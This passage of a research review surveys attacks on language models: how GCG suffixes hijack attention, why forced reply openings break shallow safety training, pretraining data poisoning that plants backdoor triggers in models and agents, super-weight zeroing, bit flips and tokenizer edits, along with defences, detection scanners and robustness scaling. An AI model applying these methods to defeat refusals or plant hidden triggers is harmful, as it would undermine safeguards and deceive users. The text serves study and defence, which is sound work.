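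### Turning the effect up and down

Ben-Tov and colleagues also strengthened the effect by modifying GCG's objective to reward attention from the template tokens to the suffix. They weakened it by finding the top 1% of attention weights from the template tokens to the user's text and cutting the corresponding contributions to a tenth of their size. This defence requires neither training nor knowledge of which tokens are adversarial.

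| Model | Universality, ordinary GCG | Universality, with attention reward | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60% | 16.3% |

The gain in universality on Qwen is about the size of the uncertainty in each figure, but on Llama it is more than fourfold. The 60% in the table results from how the researchers chose the 1,500 test prompts, so it doesn't measure how strong GCG normally is. The defence lowered scores on two tests of ordinary ability by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. The suffixes came from searches on unprotected models, so an attacker who ran a new search against the protected model might do better.

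Starting GCG from a handwritten jailbreak, with no attention reward, mostly produced similar gains in universality. These searches also began with much higher dominance, which may be one reason the starting point mattered so much in Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments.

### Attacks placed before the request

Adversarial tokens can come before a request as well as after it. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on 100 requests with the tokens in either position, then also tried each string in the other position.

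| Model (7B) | Optimised and placed before | Optimised and placed after | Optimised before, tried in both places | Optimised after, tried in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 11% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 45% | 61% | 46% |
| Mistral | 71% | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama-2 | 35% | 40% | 36% | 41% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 91% | 99% | 97% |

Neither position is better on every model. The last two columns count a success at either position, so some of the increase comes from having a second try.

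Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SlotGCG*, inserted five tokens at each possible position in 50 requests to Llama-2-7B and ran 100 steps of GCG for each one. The end of the request never gave the lowest loss. This is weaker evidence against suffixes than it sounds, because if each request had 15 equally good positions, the end would give the lowest loss in only about three of the 50.

The attention patterns are harder to reconcile with hijacking. Later layers attended more to the adversarial tokens when a suffix succeeded, as Ben-Tov and colleagues would predict, but with successful prefixes, most layers, including the later ones, attended mainly to the original request.

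However, Eddoubi and colleagues averaged attention weights from the tokens of the reply, whereas the dominance score measures what the last token before the reply receives. Jeong and colleagues measured attention from the template tokens and found that the loss tended to be lower at insertion points that attracted more of this attention, even in the middle of a request.

Attention weights could also be misleading for prefixes because a token can attend only to what comes before it. A prefix can therefore alter all the vectors of the request, which a suffix can't do. A model that attends to the request may be picking up the prefix's influence indirectly. Eddoubi and colleagues didn't test this by blocking attention from the request to the prefix, though they could have.

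Attention hijacking is therefore a well-supported explanation of how GCG suffixes work on a few fairly small models, but it doesn't yet explain adversarial strings in general. Attention weights alone also can't show which tokens caused a prediction.

### Removing a signal and replacing it

An attention head has a fixed total of attention to divide among tokens, so more for some leaves less for the rest. Bhargava and colleagues' bound on a single attention layer reflects this tradeoff. Suppose 40% of a head's attention goes to the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of the input. If an attacker adds tokens with three times the raw weight of everything else combined, that share falls to 10%.

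Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, looked for the attention heads that attended most to the system prompt. In each model, switching off up to 20 of these heads changed at most one of 39 to 50 refusals. Srivastava and Panda then optimised five tokens, placed before the request, to draw attention away from the system prompt in three layers. This attack succeeded on 36% of 200 requests to Mistral-7B and 30% to Llama-3-8B, but only 1% to Gemma-2-9B.

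They conclude that a model can compensate for a missing head but not for one that passes on the wrong information. That is plausible, but they chose the heads for their attention to the system prompt, not for their effect on refusal. Those heads may have little effect on refusal, and the five tokens may work through a different mechanism. On Gemma-2, the attack reduced attention to the system prompt by 46% in the target layers but almost never worked, so a large loss of attention isn't always enough.

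*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) offers better evidence that replacing a head's signal can break refusal. Altering the output of eight selected heads in Llama-3-8B raised attack success from 0% to over 95%, while altering random heads made little difference. How active a part of the model is does not reliably show whether it matters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), researchers took four successful attacks and switched off the three internal features that each attack activated most strongly, but the model still produced harmful content in all four cases.

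*Seeing No Evil* (2026) tried to reverse an attack on Qwen-VL, a model that also accepts images, by restoring attention to the system prompt. The attacker had altered an image to draw attention away from that prompt. Adding 2 to the system prompt's attention logits, with the altered image still in place, cut attack success from 88% to 26%. The paper concludes that the loss of attention was necessary for the attack. But adding 2 multiplies the system prompt's attention weights by 7.4 before normalization, which might make the model more cautious regardless of how the attack worked.

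### Why a short forced opening is so effective

Jailbreak searches usually look for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why that is often enough to get a harmful reply. They compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with those of the original models at each position in a harmful reply. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and were much closer after that.

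Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful reply's first token from 0.5 to 0.0001, but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.2. The model will almost never produce the whole reply by itself. But if an attacker supplies the first token, the model will produce the rest with probability 0.2, the same as before the training.

A few opening words can also make a model safer. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of test requests, but to only 2.1% when researchers started its reply with an apology and the words "but I cannot". The model has already learned from ordinary writing how a refusal continues, so safety training only has to teach it to begin one.

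Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace this imbalance between tokens to the training gradient. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, the gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The magnitude is 0.98 for a first token with a probability of 0.02, but 0.05 for a later token with a probability of 0.95. Their proof assumes that later tokens are nearly certain, but they measured probabilities closer to 0.5, so the effect is probably weaker than the theorem implies.

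Qi and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, with replies that often began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before turning into a refusal. They also trained it on ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness, which fell only slightly.

| Attack | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 forced tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
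| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on Zou and colleagues' requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The researchers changed the training and then measured the attacks, so this is causal evidence that shallow training contributes to the weakness. GCG kept more of its success than forced openings did, which fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix does more than force the opening.

A forced opening seems to work mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue text. When Kwon stopped the early part of a reply from attending to the forced opening, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Removing the same amount of attention from other tokens gave a refusal rate of 1%. In a version of the model with no safety training, and so no safety mechanism for the opening to disable, blocking the same attention reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. Most of these tests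 used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though the result without safety training also held at 7 billion.

A reply is also vulnerable after its opening. Lyu and colleagues let a model start a refusal, inserted a short harmful phrase and asked it to continue. The phrase could redirect the reply even after a long refusal. The model may still have information about the harm at that stage. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the tokens that open the model's turn partway through a reply. The vectors at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text much more clearly than the vectors at the reply's own tokens did.

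Newer training methods aim to extend the effect further into the reply. With the method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training, and the models resisted forced openings better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before it commits to an answer, which moves most of the change out of the opening tokens. Both papers still treat shallow training as a common problem.

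### Length, target and the pull of the request

Most tokens in a GCG suffix seem to contribute to the attack. *Mask-GCG* (2025) classed about 83% of them as high-impact and could remove only 7.5% of the suffix without reducing success. A shorter suffix might still work, because a new search could find different tokens. The length needed depends heavily on the model. Srivastava and Panda found that five tokens were enough for about a third of requests to two models but almost never worked on Gemma-2.

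The effect of a forced opening depends on its wording and on how strongly it commits the model. Kwon tried to restore refusal by adding a vector associated with harmful requests to the model's activations. This worked 86% of the time after the single word "Sure", but at most 12% after a long opening in which the model promised a detailed guide. When the model was made to promise a poem instead, none of the replies contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% for the usual opening. An attacker therefore needs a target opening that commits the model to the actual request rather than just to agreeing, as Zou and colleagues assumed when they chose theirs.

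The request also works against the attack by making the model more likely to refuse. Researchers often measure this effect with a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), the best predictor of whether a suffix would work on new requests or models was how far it moved the vectors away from this direction. On some models, the request's alignment with the direction was also a strong predictor. These are mainly correlations, although the researchers also used them to design stronger attacks.

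The request affects the outcome most when the attack is weak. In Kwon's tests, nearly every request succeeded with a full-strength opening, however harmful the model's internal vectors indicated it was. With a weaker opening, the model still refused 41 of 70 requests, and the strength of the harm signal partly predicted which ones. An attacker may also be able to weaken that signal with harmless text. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) attributes some jailbreaks of reasoning models to long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving, which weaken the refusal signal before the model answers.

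## Experiments that alter training data, weights or the tokenizer

An attacker can also alter the system's training data, weights or tokenizer instead of the user's prompt. This can take very little computation, and the change affects everyone who uses the system.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting text in a model's training data. Earlier experiments assumed the attacker controls a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data.

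Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To do this, the trigger has to spread next-token probability over a large part of the vocabulary. The researchers measured this as the rise in the perplexity of the model's output when they added the trigger to a prompt. At a rise of 50, the text was already visibly damaged.

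The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on those 420,000 tokens takes about 3 × 10^16 FLOPs, a third of the smaller budget in *Claudini*, and the developer pays for that compute.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution by clean text. Clean documents also don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them may do little to weaken what the model has learned about it.

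General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoning raised perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ depended on the poisoned share of the data, ε, roughly as

Δ ≈ C ε^a

where C and a vary with model size and training time. If the amount of poison stays fixed and the clean data doubles, ε falls by about half and the damage shrinks by a factor of about 2^a. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs more poison as datasets grow, while one who wants only a trigger may not.

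The number of poisoned examples also matters most in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to take a hidden extra action when a trigger appeared. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples worked reliably, even when they made up 49% of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also fired without the trigger, which makes them much easier to notice.

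### What survives later training

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, which could remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. They didn't test whether pretraining backdoors survive instruction and safety training.

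In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then turned each model into a command-line agent with three stages of clean training. The target was a fixed command, and an attack counted as a success if the agent produced it at least once in 32 tries.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
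| Ordinary text that occurs in the user's own request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string planted in material the agent reads | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The documents behind these results stated in plain prose that the command is the correct response to the trigger. Documents that showed example conversations were far less effective, reaching only 3.2% on the largest model with the ordinary trigger. The plain-prose documents are also harder for data filters to detect.

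These attacks are much larger than the one with 250 documents. By the paper's figures, 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. A near-constant number of documents may still be enough to produce a complex behaviour, but that number is probably far above 250.

Another follow-up found that poisoning had less effect on larger models after clean fine-tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one brand over a rival, with no trigger. At a 0.1% poison rate, their 1.3-billion-parameter model gave the favoured brand the higher probability in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% in a clean model. Clean fine-tuning reduced this 19-point gap to 2.6 points. In their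 smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it reduced the gap from 18.6 points to 7.4.

The two results may differ because clean fine-tuning rarely changes a rule that applies only after a particular trigger string, whereas a general preference can affect many ordinary replies. The studies also used different model sizes and measures of success, so it isn't clear how a backdoor in a much larger model would fare.

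### Getting poison into the data

The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers, but the planted text has to reach the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of this for comments on public web pages, using simulated comments to avoid interfering with real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the simulated comments, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality pages. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Roughly 6,000 of those pages would have comments.

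That estimate is probably too favourable to the attacker. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In the researchers' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims about brands and similar subjects.

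### Finding a hidden trigger

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

Microsoft (2026) developed a scanner that looks for side effects of poisoning. When a poisoned model is given the markers from its own chat template, it tends to repeat fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and tests whether any behave like a trigger. A real trigger draws attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, much as GCG suffixes do, and makes the output far more predictable. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

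The scanner needs the model's weights but no gradients, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Triggers that produce gibberish are harder to detect because they make the output less predictable instead of more. Memorised fragments can also be rare in a model's output. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 unprompted samples from a backdoored model was related to the backdoor. The trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter, not a fixed string, so this result is weak evidence about simpler backdoors.

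Someone who only runs an agent can monitor its actions. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But all the malicious calls were identical, so the result doesn't show how well it would catch different ones.

### Weights that a model can't do without

Most individual weights in a language model matter very little. But Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single "super weight" to zero could raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing.

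Super weights lie mostly in the feed-forward steps, where they create unusually large values that persist through later layers whatever the prompt. According to Graphcore Research's summary of that work, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, super weights lower the probabilities of very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the full stop. Removing them can shift probability from *mat* to these tokens after "The cat sat on the".

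Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models. The table shows accuracy on four-option science questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
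| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights had no measurable effect. The researchers conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but they chose those weights by size alone. For the models in the table, they used positions that Yu and colleagues had found by looking for spikes in the model's internal values. One of the five models was Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, so the way they chose the weights may well explain the lack of effect.

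Finding a super weight can take as little as one forward pass, which is about 10^12 FLOPs for a 7-billion-parameter model and a short text. The attacker also needs write access to the weights. Someone who only wants to break the model could delete the weight file instead, although that would be easier to diagnose.

### Flipping single bits

An attacker may be able to change weights without permission to edit the file that stores them. Computers store each weight as bits, and flipping one bit can change the number greatly. In a signed 8-bit format, 5 is 00000101, and flipping the first bit gives −123. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

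Bit-flip attacks exploit hardware faults such as Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of memory disturbs bits in neighbouring rows. *SBFA* (2025) reports that a single well-chosen flip reduced several models' accuracy to near zero. The critical bits were spread over many layers and types of weight, so protecting a few known super weights wouldn't prevent the attack.

Redirecting a prediction takes more precision than wrecking it, because the attacker has to produce a chosen output without obvious damage elsewhere. A model computes each token's logit by multiplying the entries of its final vector by that token's weights and adding up the results. If one entry is 4 and an attacker raises the matching weight for *violin* from 0.10 to 0.85, the logit rises by 3, as in the opening section's example. But the same change affects every prompt for which that entry is large, so *violin* may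 appear in unrelated replies.

*Invisible Hands* (2025) describes the usual search for bits to flip, which is similar to GCG. The attacker uses gradients to shortlist weights, simulates flipping their bits and keeps the flip with the greatest effect. According to *TFL* (2026), an earlier attack, PrisonBreak, needed fewer than 25 flips to make models produce content they had been trained to refuse. However, most bit-flip attacks on language models still damage the model generally instead of producing a chosen output.

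In tests reported in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), attackers given 60 to 120 seconds to physically flip one to three specific bits succeeded about 96% to 98% of the time. An attacker must also know where the critical bits are and run code on hardware that shares memory with the model.

### Making a model read "deny" as "allow"

The tokenizer is often the easiest part to alter because its vocabulary is usually a readable text file. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives an example with BERT, an older language model. The input is "deny all unauthorized users", and the attacker changes one number in the file.

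| Word | Normal token ID | Token ID after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| deny | 9772 | 3499 |
| all | 2035 | 2035 |
| unauthorized | 24641 | 24641 |
| users | 5198 | 5198 |

If an attacker edits the tokenizer so that "deny" is encoded as 3499, the ID for "allow" in the unaltered vocabulary, a person who types "deny all unauthorized users" sends the model "allow all unauthorized users". The weights haven't changed, and the model's next-token probabilities are correct for the sentence it receives. An attacker can also tamper with the conversion back to text, so that the model outputs "deny" and the user reads "allow".

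The edit takes almost no computation, but the attacker needs write access to the tokenizer file, its cached copy or the place it is downloaded from. Logs that record only text may show nothing unusual, so NVIDIA recommends recording token IDs as well.

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, turned this kind of edit into a backdoor. One version swaps the vocabulary entries of trigger words with those of words with very different meanings. To reverse a judgement about "good" and "great", the attack finds words near their opposite and pairs each trigger with one of them, making the total distance between paired embeddings as large as possible. The other version inserts a word by making the tokenizer split a name such as "Obama" into two pieces and reassigning one of them, so the model might read "good obama".

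Swapping entries in the tokenizer file changed how three sentiment classifiers labeled 78% to 87% of trigger sentences. Performance on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points. The success rates for one of the two datasets are rough, because they are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that it had only 32 trigger sentences. The experiments covered classification, name recognition and translation, not chat models, but any model that relies on a tokenizer file is exposed to the same kind of edit.

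### Integrity checks

Operators can guard against tampering directly by checking that a file is still the one its developer released. They can compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its entire contents, and refuse to load the file if the hash differs from a trusted value. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different hash. This check detects edits to both weights and tokenizers.

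Looking for two words with the same token ID would expose the "deny" edit but not a swap, because a swap leaves every word with its own ID. Checking the tokenizer file's hash would expose both. NVIDIA recommends checks at runtime because an attacker could alter the file during start-up or direct the software to another copy. A bit flip in memory changes the loaded weights but not the stored file, so the operator would have to check the loaded weights repeatedly.

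Checking a file's hash can't detect poisoning that happened before the developer computed the hash, or a backdoor that the model's publisher planted, as in *SilentCall*. In both cases the file matches what the publisher released, so the operator has to examine the model's behaviour or its training data.

### Compared with attacks on the prompt

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Attacker's computation | How long the effect lasts |
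|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | A way to put text in the prompt | Often around 10^17 FLOPs | While the string is in the input |
| Data poisoning | Text that the developer will collect | Very little | Until clean training removes it, if it does |
| Zeroing a super weight | Write access to the weights | About 10^12 FLOPs | Until someone restores the file |
| Bit flip | Code on hardware that shares the model's memory | Depends on the search | Until the operator reloads the model |
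| Tokenizer edit | Write access to the tokenizer file | Almost none | Until someone restores the file |

FLOP counts greatly understate the difficulty of these attacks, because getting access to the training data, weights or tokenizer is usually the hard part. An attacker who finds an adversarial suffix can try it within seconds and adjust it if it fails, whereas someone who poisons web pages may wait months for a developer to collect them and can't be sure that any will survive the filters. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

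Once an alteration is in place, the attacker needs no additional resources to affect each new user. Altering a tokenizer can also affect many models, since hundreds of derived models may share it. If the trigger is ordinary text, the attacker doesn't need to act again, because users will supply the trigger themselves.

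## Experiments on model size and compute

Most experiments so far have used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while companies deploy much larger ones. If size made models much harder to attack, those experiments would be a poor guide to deployed systems. Developers can also use compute for defence, either once in training or every time a model answers, and attackers can respond by searching for longer.

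### Size alone

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* covers ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the form tested, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The researchers fine-tuned the Pythia models to choose between two labels on six tasks. The first two are standard tasks, spotting spam and judging whether an IMDB film review is positive. In the next two, the model picks the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. In the last two, it decides whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer. The Qwen2.5 models did the first four tasks, and their chat versions also did a generation task that tests whether they answer harmful requests.

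The attacks were GCG, BEAST and a baseline that tries random ten-token suffixes. The researchers counted only examples that a model got right before the attack, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't count as successful attacks.

Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. GCG's success rate on film reviews fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. Its success rate on spam rose as model size increased from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Size made no clear difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to attack on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

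In these comparisons, the researchers ran GCG for only ten steps on three of the tasks and two on the others, to avoid success rates near 0% or 100%. The results therefore show only how well models of different sizes resist the start of a GCG search.

On the generation task, larger models were consistently harder to attack. The researchers think this is because the chat models had safety training, and larger models seem to learn from it more efficiently. However, the smallest model refused only about 56% of harmful requests even without an attack, so many of its refusals may have been easy to overturn.

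Other studies also report mixed results. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG worked less well on larger models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attack success tended to fall with size across seven models, but the trend was not statistically significant. Attacks succeeded on 62% of attempts against the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and 31% against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so training probably mattered more than size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three models that score other models' replies, with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool.

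In a larger comparison, *Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) ran 11 black-box jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Seven of the 11 succeeded more often against the larger model, though mostly by small margins.

### More compute for the attacker

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, the relationship between an attack's success rate p and its compute C was roughly

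log10(p / (1 − p)) = a log10(C) + b

where a and b depend on the model, task and attack. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so the odds grow in proportion to C^a. If a is 0.5, four times as much compute doubles the odds. That raises a success rate of 1% to about 2%, 50% to 67%, and 90% to 95%. A low success rate after a short search is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from a longer one.

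Larger models always took more FLOPs to attack because every attack has to run the model, so the number of steps is a better measure of resistance. Larger Pythia models needed more steps to reach a given success rate, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number.

All the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so a given number of attack steps uses the same share of a model's training compute at every size. With 128 candidates per step and 100 tokens of text, 128 steps of GCG use about two millionths of the training compute.

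### Adversarial training and the offence-defence slope

The researchers then trained the classifiers on attacked examples. In each round, they ran GCG on 200 more training examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the classifier on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. They lengthened the GCG search from 8 steps to 64 as training went on.

On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance but more total FLOPs, because each round took more compute.

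The protection also worked against BEAST, an attack not used in training, but it depended on where the adversarial tokens were. When the researchers moved them from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. When they put the tokens at the start, no model was reliably protected. Part of what the models learned may have been to discount odd text at the end of an input.

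To compare attack and defence, the researchers plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute spent on adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope of the line is the offence-defence slope. At a slope of 1, doubling the training compute doubles the compute the attacker needs, while at a slope of 0.5 the developer has to quadruple the training compute for the same effect.

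The slope was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gains ground if the developer and the attacker both keep doubling their compute. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

The researchers still think that defence could win in the long run, because a developer can also switch to a larger model. Attack steps and training rounds both take more compute on a larger model, so this favours neither side. But larger models need fewer training rounds, which moves their lines in the defender's favour. Suppose that using 100 times as much compute to train the same model raises the compute needed for an attack only 10 times, a slope of 0.5. If using the same training compute on a larger model raised the compute needed for an attack 300 times, the slope would be 1.24.

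This is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters that choose between two labels. The comparison is also between the compute needed to attack a single input and the compute needed to train the whole model. A developer trains the model once, while an attacker has to repeat the attack for each new input unless one suffix works on many. A slope below 1 therefore measures how quickly the protection loses value, but not which side needs more compute in total.

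### Compute to 50% risk

Ehghaghi and colleagues used risk-compute curves to measure how much compute attacks on chat models use. The vertical axis is the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded so far, and the horizontal axis is the average compute used per request. An attack stops running on a request once it succeeds.

Suppose an attack tries ten requests and each step uses one unit of compute. If four requests succeed at the first step and two more at the second, the success rate after two steps is 60%. The attack uses an average of (4 × 1 + 6 × 2) / 10, or 1.6 units per request, which is its compute to 50% risk. If the attack never reaches 50% within its step limit, the researchers record this compute as infinite.

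The table shows their results for three Qwen2.5 chat models, with compute in trillions of FLOPs. The template attack puts the request into ready-made jailbreak prompts, chosen at random.

| Parameters | GCG, compute to 50% | GCG, success after ten steps | Templates, compute to 50% | Templates, success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
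| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The compute needed for GCG rose twentyfold, while the compute needed for the templates rose less than threefold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size protects strongly against GCG but hardly at all against templates.

GCG needs more compute on larger models partly because each attack step takes more compute. The largest model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step on it takes about 14 times as much. This leaves only a factor of about 1.4 that greater resistance to the attack could explain.

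But that reading leaves out the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks every reply. The totals include its compute, which doesn't depend on the size of the model under attack. One check appears to take about 8 trillion FLOPs, nearly all the compute used by the template attack on the smallest model. This is an estimate from the totals in the table, because the text lengths given in the paper imply much higher totals than the ones it reports. With the judge included, a GCG step takes only about five times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. The average number of steps must then have risen about fourfold, from around two on the smallest model to around seven on the largest.

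Size therefore made the models more resistant to GCG, by more than the simple arithmetic suggests. But the contrast with templates is weaker than it looks, because the judge's fixed cost obscures much of the increase in both attacks' costs. Without the judge, the same estimates imply that the cost rose about 55-fold for GCG and 35-fold for templates.

The limit of ten steps matters more. A default GCG run has 500. Here the suffix started as 20 exclamation marks and changed by one token per step, so at least half of them remained at the end. The 73% success rate against the largest model therefore comes from a very early stage of the search. Even the largest compute figure in the table is 0.4% of the smaller budget in *Claudini*, and would cost a fraction of a cent at the rental prices in the opening section.

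### Later training can weaken earlier training

Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, one from each stage of its training. The base model had only learned to predict text. Its developers then trained it to imitate good replies (supervised fine-tuning), to favour the better of two replies (preference training), and finally to give answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. In the PAIR attack, a second language model rewrites the request after each failed attempt.

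| Stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates | Templates, compute to 50% (trillion FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% | 52.4 |
| Preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% | 40.9 |
| Training on checkable answers | 54% | 79% | 90% | 25.7 |

All four versions have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the differences. Supervised fine-tuning gave the most protection, and later training removed much of it. The same pattern appeared on a second set of requests, although the two sets overlap. The researchers suggest that the later stages put too little weight on refusals, but they didn't test this. They also studied only one model family, so other training methods could have different effects.

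Safety training also had uneven effects. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% on Qwen3-4B to 75% on the safety-trained version. The template attack's success rate barely changed, from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%.

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute GCG's success to the safety training, which used attacks written in ordinary language. That could explain why the training didn't protect against gibberish, but not why it made the model easier to attack. The protection also varied by subject. Reaching 50% risk with templates took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime.

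### What counts as a success

The automated judge could have distorted these comparisons because it received the latest version of the prompt, not the original request. In one published PAIR example, the original request was for help downloading from a piracy site without getting caught. By the tenth step, PAIR had turned this into a question about using a torrent program to share open-source software. The target model gave a harmless answer, but the judge marked it unsafe, so the attack counted as a success.

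Errors like this probably inflate PAIR's results most, because its prompts can drift away from the request, while GCG leaves the request unchanged. The judge could also affect the comparison between training stages if later versions of Tulu 3 gave longer, more helpful answers to prompts that had become harmless.

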